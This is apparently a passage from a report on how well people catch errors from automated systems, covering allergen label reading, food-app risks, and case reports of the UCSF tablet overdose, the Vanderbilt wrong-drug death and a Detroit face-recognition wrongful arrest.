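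Their caution seems justified. Half of the adults who eat out or buy takeaways reported a reaction or a near miss in the previous six months. The last time it happened, 87% of them had taken some precaution before ordering, and 60% had told the business about their allergy or intolerance. Similarly, 26 of the Dutch patients' 37 reactions to meals outside the home happened even though they had called the restaurant beforehand or told the staff.

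These figures show that asking a waiter fails fairly often. They leave out the meals at which the waiter's answer prevented a reaction, so they aren't evidence that asking is useless. We can't tell from the survey how many of the failures came from a wrong answer, a misunderstood order or cross-contact in the kitchen.

### What surveys of habits can show

A survey of how often people say they look for an allergen doesn't measure how often they find one. All 28 parents in the milk-label study said they read labels, and 25 said they did so every time they bought a product. The parents still misread about a quarter of the labels in the test.

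Finding labels easy to read is also poor evidence of skill at reading them. In *Food allergies and allergens in Lebanon*, 63% of 1,100 people said that ingredients are easy to understand, but none of them had to find an allergen on an actual packet. *Perceptions of precautionary labelling among parents of children with food allergy* found that only 48% of Australian parents whose child had suffered anaphylaxis considered ingredient lists easy. People may learn from a bad experience how easily they can miss something.

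Comparisons between careful and careless people can even make care seem to increase the risk of a reaction. In the Food Standards Agency's survey, 55% of the adults who nearly always or very often disclose their condition had recently had a reaction, compared with 42% of all adults surveyed. The agency suggests that people may become more likely to speak up after a reaction. In the Dutch study, 58% of the patients who later had reactions had said at the start that they always read labels, compared with 43% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and the patients who reacted also had more allergens to avoid on average.

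Surveys that recruit only through allergy groups probably overstate how carefully ordinary allergic shoppers read labels. *A Survey of Allergic Consumers and Allergists on Precautionary Allergen Labelling* drew 774 of its 1,080 Canadian respondents from an allergy organisation's database and the rest from a commercial panel. Among the organisation's contacts, 74% had several food allergies and 63% avoided peanut, compared with 57% and 30% of the panel.

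Surveys are most useful for finding out when people don't check labels. According to *Characteristics and purchasing behaviours of food-allergic consumers and those who buy food*, a British survey of 1,000 people, nearly two-thirds always read the label the first time they buy a product, but only a third read it every time. Skipping the label on a familiar product saves effort and is usually harmless, but it can be dangerous if the manufacturer has changed the recipe. An app could tell shoppers which of their regular products have changed, if its database is up to date.

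### Children, foreign languages and small print

Young children need someone else to read the label, and it isn't always a parent. In the Canadian emergency study, more than 65% of the adults supervising when a child reacted were not the child's parents. In the British scheme, 8% of the reactions with known circumstances happened at the home of a friend or relative and 12% at a place of education. A parent may know that her son's allergy includes cashew and pistachio, but a neighbour may remember only "nuts" and look for that word.

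An app on the parent's phone doesn't help the neighbour. If the neighbour installs it, she has to enter the right allergens, and she lacks the experience that would let the parent doubt a green result.

Even experienced label readers can miss an allergen listed in a foreign language. A woman who has avoided cashews for 20 years may not recognise *anacardi* on an Italian packet. The parents in the milk-label study named foreign-language ingredients as one reason for their mistakes. Allergy Aware, a Canadian educational site, advises people not to buy food with ingredients in a language they don't understand. That advice is safe for a shopper at home with other choices, but hard to follow on a two-week trip abroad.

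Translation software could help such a traveller more than it helps someone who can read the packet, because she may have almost no chance of finding the allergen on her own. But she can't tell whether the software skipped a line or mistranslated a word. She could reduce the risk by learning the names of her allergen before the trip and looking for them herself.

Poor sight can also keep people from reading labels. Three of the 16 unread labels in the Dutch study were illegible, and parents in the milk-label study complained of small or unclear print. None of these studies gives separate results for people with poor sight, so their catch rate is unknown. Enlarging a photo of the ingredient list would let some of them check an app's answer. Those who can't read even the enlarged text could have the phone read the whole list aloud, so they could at least listen for their allergen instead of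 relying on a one-word verdict.

### How a green result changes label reading

None of these studies measures how an app's "safe" answer changes the way people read labels. This is a serious gap, because how often users catch a false "safe" answer depends on how they read the label after seeing that answer. The tests without apps give at best a rough upper limit on the catch rate, since a reassuring answer is unlikely to make anyone read more carefully.

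Zurzolo, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Are food allergic consumers ready for informative precautionary allergen labelling?*, asked consumers whether they would use an app, a symbol on the packet or a free telephone line for information. Their answers can't show whether people who used the app would stop reading the packet.

Indirect evidence suggests that some people would check less after a green result. In the Dutch study, 13 of the 16 unread labels belonged to food that the patient had eaten before, didn't expect to contain the allergen, or thought was safe. A green result would give people another reason to think a food is safe. When the Food Standards Agency asked adults how they would behave in several imagined restaurants, 69% said they would be certain or likely to mention their allergy if staff asked about allergies, compared with 59% if they could already see written allergen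 information. Written information is usually worth having, but it may replace some of the conversations that would have caught a mistake.

Automation bias would have a similar effect. But an app might also have the opposite effect by reminding a forgetful shopper to think about her allergy.

An experiment could test whether an incorrect green label makes allergic shoppers less likely to notice their allergen. Researchers could ask shoppers which real packets on a shelf they would buy, without letting them eat anything. One group would use an app that showed green for a product whose ingredient list contained their allergen, and another would have no app. Cameras could record who turned the packet over, to separate people who didn't look from those who looked and missed the word. If 80% of the shoppers without the app rejected the dangerous product and 65% of those with it did, about 140 people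 in each group would be enough to detect the difference reliably. A third group could see the green result beside an enlarged ingredient list, to test whether that display gets shoppers to check the ingredients.

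## Case reports of checks that failed

Investigators can sometimes trace an error past every person who had a chance to stop it. Their reports can show how a check fails in practice, which is hard to see in averages from experiments and surveys. Three detailed cases come from two American hospitals and a police department, where computer logs and paperwork recorded much of what happened.

### Thirty-nine tablets in San Francisco

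In 2013, staff at a University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) hospital gave a 16-year-old boy 39 antibiotic tablets instead of one. Robert Wachter, the chief of hospital medicine there, built his book *The Digital Doctor* around the case and confirmed the numbers in UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015).

The error began when a resident (a doctor still in training) tried to order 160 milligrams, the amount in one tablet. She typed 160, but the order screen's default unit was milligrams per kilogram of body weight, according to *Wachter’s Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*. The software therefore multiplied 160 by the boy's weight, which must have been about 39 kilograms.

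The software also warned her that the dose was much too high. She overrode the warning, probably because most of the alerts she had seen were unnecessary, according to ALiEM, an education site for emergency doctors. A pharmacist was supposed to catch such mistakes, but the people who checked the order saw the right number and missed the wrong unit, as Wachter explained in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015). A robot then packed the tablets.

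According to GBH's *When technology and patient care collide* (2016), the nurse thought 39 tablets seemed a lot and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. Instead she scanned the barcode on the first tablet, and the computer confirmed that the dose was 39. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, and gave him the tablets. He had a seizure and nearly died.

The nurse's scan wrongly labeled the dose safe. The software compared the tablets with the order, so it could have detected that the pharmacy had sent the wrong drug, but not that the resident had ordered the wrong dose. The tablets filled half a cup, which was better evidence than the scan, but the nurse checked her doubt against the same order that had caused the error. Calling the resident to ask how many tablets she had meant to order would have been an independent check.

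The nurse was suspicious before she scanned the dose, but the scan confirmed it. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, instead reports that safety systems flagged the dose each time and that people kept it because everyone trusted the computer. The difference matters because more noticeable warnings might have helped the resident, but the nurse's scan gave her no warning to notice.

### The wrong drug at Vanderbilt

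In December 2017, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville used an override on a computerised medicine cabinet and took out the wrong drug. The patient, a 75-year-old woman recovering from a brain bleed, was waiting for a scan and had asked for something to calm her because she was claustrophobic. A doctor ordered the sedative midazolam, whose brand name is Versed. A pharmacist approved the order at 2:49 p.m., which made the drug available in the cabinet under the patient's name. Ten minutes later, the nurse instead took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those a patient needs to breathe.

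The nurse could not find Versed on the patient's list. The cabinet showed generic names by default, so the sedative was probably listed as "midazolam". She switched to the override function, which lets nurses take drugs in an emergency before a pharmacist reviews the order. While talking to a trainee, she typed "VE" and picked the first drug on the list. The screen displayed a red warning that overrides were for urgent orders.

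The vial's red cap carried a warning that the drug was a paralysing agent. PSQH's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* reports that the nurse noticed the drug was a powder and turned the vial over to read the mixing instructions, but never read the name on the front. Versed comes only as a liquid, so the powder was a sign that she had the wrong drug, but she treated mixing it as an extra step in preparing the right one.

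She injected the drug and left. Half an hour after she had opened the cabinet, staff called an emergency team because the patient had no pulse. They restarted her heart, but the patient died early the next morning.

A barcode scan would probably have exposed this error, but the radiology department did not yet have scanners. The order was correct, and the scan would have shown that the drug did not match it. A scan cannot catch a mistake in the order itself, as in San Francisco, where the tablets matched an incorrect order.

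In its statement in Nashville Medical News' *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan*, the hospital blamed a staff member who had "bypassed multiple safety mechanisms". The staff member did bypass them, but PSQH points out that the hospital had no specific precautions for removing a paralysing drug by override, although it listed such drugs as high-risk. The override was meant for emergencies, but nothing prevented staff from using it for a patient who was merely anxious.

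Vanderbilt later removed vecuronium from the drugs that nurses could take by override, which amounts to a hard stop. It left a similar drug, rocuronium, on the list because a delay in an emergency could harm a patient. When inspectors visited the following autumn, a pharmacist typed "RO" to demonstrate an override, and the drawer containing rocuronium opened. The bin had a bright warning sticker, which would help only if the nurse read it.

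Food apps that rely on a search box can lead to a similar mistake. A shopper who types "pesto" and taps the first result may get a "no nuts" label that correctly describes another company's jar.

### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

Robert Williams spent about 30 hours in jail in January 2020 after face-recognition software wrongly linked him to a theft. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), from his lawsuit against Detroit, describes how it happened. The complaint gives Williams's side of the case, but it also quotes the city's former police chief, who called the detective's work "sloppy".

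In October 2018, a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola store. Five months later, the police submitted a blurry still from the store's video for a face search. The search report named Williams because the still resembled his expired driver's licence photo, although his current photo had not come up as a likely match. The report did not show a confidence score or the other candidates, but it included a warning in capital letters that the match was only a lead and not grounds for arrest.

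A detective then tried to show photos to people who had been in the store, but Shinola did not want its employees to have to appear in court. He turned instead to a security consultant who had seen only the video. Another detective told her that face recognition had already produced a match. She compared six photos with a still from the video and picked Williams.

This lineup mostly repeated the software's match, though it looked like separate evidence. The software had selected Williams because his photo resembled the man in the video, so a person comparing photos with the same video was likely to select him too. In Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), Williams's lawyer Philip Mayor singles out lineups of this kind as a particular problem.

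Better evidence was available. A salesperson had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds. The police also had a licence plate number they associated with the thief, which had no connection to Williams. Nobody checked where Williams was at the time of the theft. He was on his way home from work outside Detroit.

A supervisor, a prosecutor and a magistrate all approved the next steps. Their approvals added little protection because the warrant request omitted the fact that the consultant had not witnessed the theft. The detective also did not send the video to the prosecutor's office or the magistrate.

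The officers finally realised they had the wrong man when one of them showed Williams the still, and he held it up to his face and said that it wasn't him. But they had no authority to release him, and he stayed in jail for about eight more hours.

The former police chief also roughly estimated that the technology would misidentify people 96% of the time if the police used it by itself. If that is close, detectives have to reject about 24 of every 25 leads, and a lineup based on the same image can't do that reliably.

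Detroit police banned face recognition for nonviolent thefts in September 2019, more than three months before officers arrested Williams, but the department did not make detectives apply its new rules to searches they had already run. A food app's developer would make the same mistake by improving the software but leaving the old labels in place. Detroit police also wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking in 2023, when she was heavily pregnant. According to Michigan Public, the real carjacker had not been visibly pregnant.

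Williams received a $300,000 settlement, and a federal court will oversee the city's compliance for four years, according to MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*. The ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy* explains that the police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face match or on a lineup that directly follows one. This rule is stronger than the warning on the report because it requires different evidence rather than just more caution.

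### Users who complain about food entries

TechRadar's *This is a neverending fight* describes Reddit complaints about Google Health, an AI tool that works with Fitbit devices and helps users record what they eat. One user reported that it greatly overestimated the calories in eggs, underestimated those in Greek yogurt and drew on a food database full of wrong entries. Another said it often failed to add foods on request and then logged them inaccurately. A third gave up because getting the entries right was too much trouble.

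These few Reddit posts are weak evidence. They show that some users notice some errors and struggle to get them corrected, but not how many errors other users missed. Calories in eggs and yogurt are also relatively easy to check, because many people who count calories know roughly what to expect and yogurt pots print the figure. Google has since let users hide the tool, which keeps them from seeing its mistakes but doesn't correct them.

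Absurd errors are the most likely to attract attention. Futurism reported that the Indian delivery site Zomato described a restaurant's "Chicken Pops" as itchy blisters caused by a virus. The writer suspected that AI had confused the dish with chickenpox but had no confirmation. Any customer could see the mistake, but a korma description that omitted the cashews would look normal.

The same article cites a Reddit user who claims that the delivery service DoorDash replaces restaurants' short descriptions with AI-written ones. If so, the replacement could erase a restaurant's allergen warning, just as a software update can erase a correction.

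### What a single case can establish

One case can disprove a claim that a check always works. The San Francisco overdose, for example, showed that scanning barcodes doesn't guarantee the right dose. But a case doesn't show how often the check fails, because nobody has counted the times it worked. Wachter says that patients are far safer with computers than without them, and his account of the overdose doesn't contradict that.

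Errors that someone catches seldom become case reports because little happens afterwards. If the nurse had called the resident, the boy would have taken one tablet and the other 38 would have gone back to the pharmacy. The hospital might have recorded a near miss, but Wachter would probably not have centered a book on it.

Readers of a case report know the outcome, which makes every missed clue look obvious. Nurses sometimes see strange doses that turn out to be right, and a nurse who stopped for every one would delay many treatments. Judging whether this nurse should have trusted her doubt would require knowing how often such doubts are justified.

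Detroit may eventually provide better numbers on how often detectives skipped the verification they were supposed to do. Fortune (2024) reports that the settlement requires the police to review cases from 2017 to 2023 in which they used face recognition, and to notify a prosecutor if they find an arrest made without independent evidence. The review may still miss some wrong matches, because a case looks solved when an innocent person pleads guilty, and Mayor says that people arrested after a face match and a lineup often face heavy pressure to do so.

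### Why an allergic reaction might leave no record

An allergic reaction caused by an automated label would be much harder to reconstruct. In Paul Wilson's case, the lid of the curry still had "no nuts" written on it, and the Vanderbilt cabinet recorded the minute the nurse took out the drug. An app's green result disappears when the user closes the screen. If the developer corrects the entry the next day and keeps no log, nobody can prove what the diner saw. A menu filter leaves even less evidence, because it displays no written label.

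Someone also has to connect the reaction with the app. A doctor treating anaphylaxis needs to know that the patient ate cashew, but doesn't need to know why she thought the curry was free of it. The patient may blame the restaurant, and she may be right if it supplied the app's information. If the cause was cross-contact, she may never find out whether the label was wrong about the recipe. Many reactions go unreported whatever their cause, and the British pilot scheme missed most of the accidental ones.

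Even a fatal hospital error can nearly escape notice. The Vanderbilt nurse told the doctors about her mistake the same afternoon, but the death certificate listed the brain bleed as the cause, and the hospital did not report the error to the state health department. Inspectors began interviewing staff about ten months later.

Fear of punishment may keep other people quiet. Prosecutors charged the Vanderbilt nurse with homicide, and *Avoiding the blame game in preventing medical errors*, from the patient-safety organisation ECRI, argues that such charges lead staff to hide errors. This is an argument rather than a measurement of how many errors staff conceal. A cook who trusted the labelling software, or a parent who feels guilty about having trusted an app, might also keep quiet.

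Doctors and reporting schemes could identify some of these cases by asking patients whether they had used an app and what it had displayed. Investigators could check the answer only if the developer had logged the label or the patient had taken a screenshot before eating. Patients are least likely to think of taking a screenshot when the label is green.
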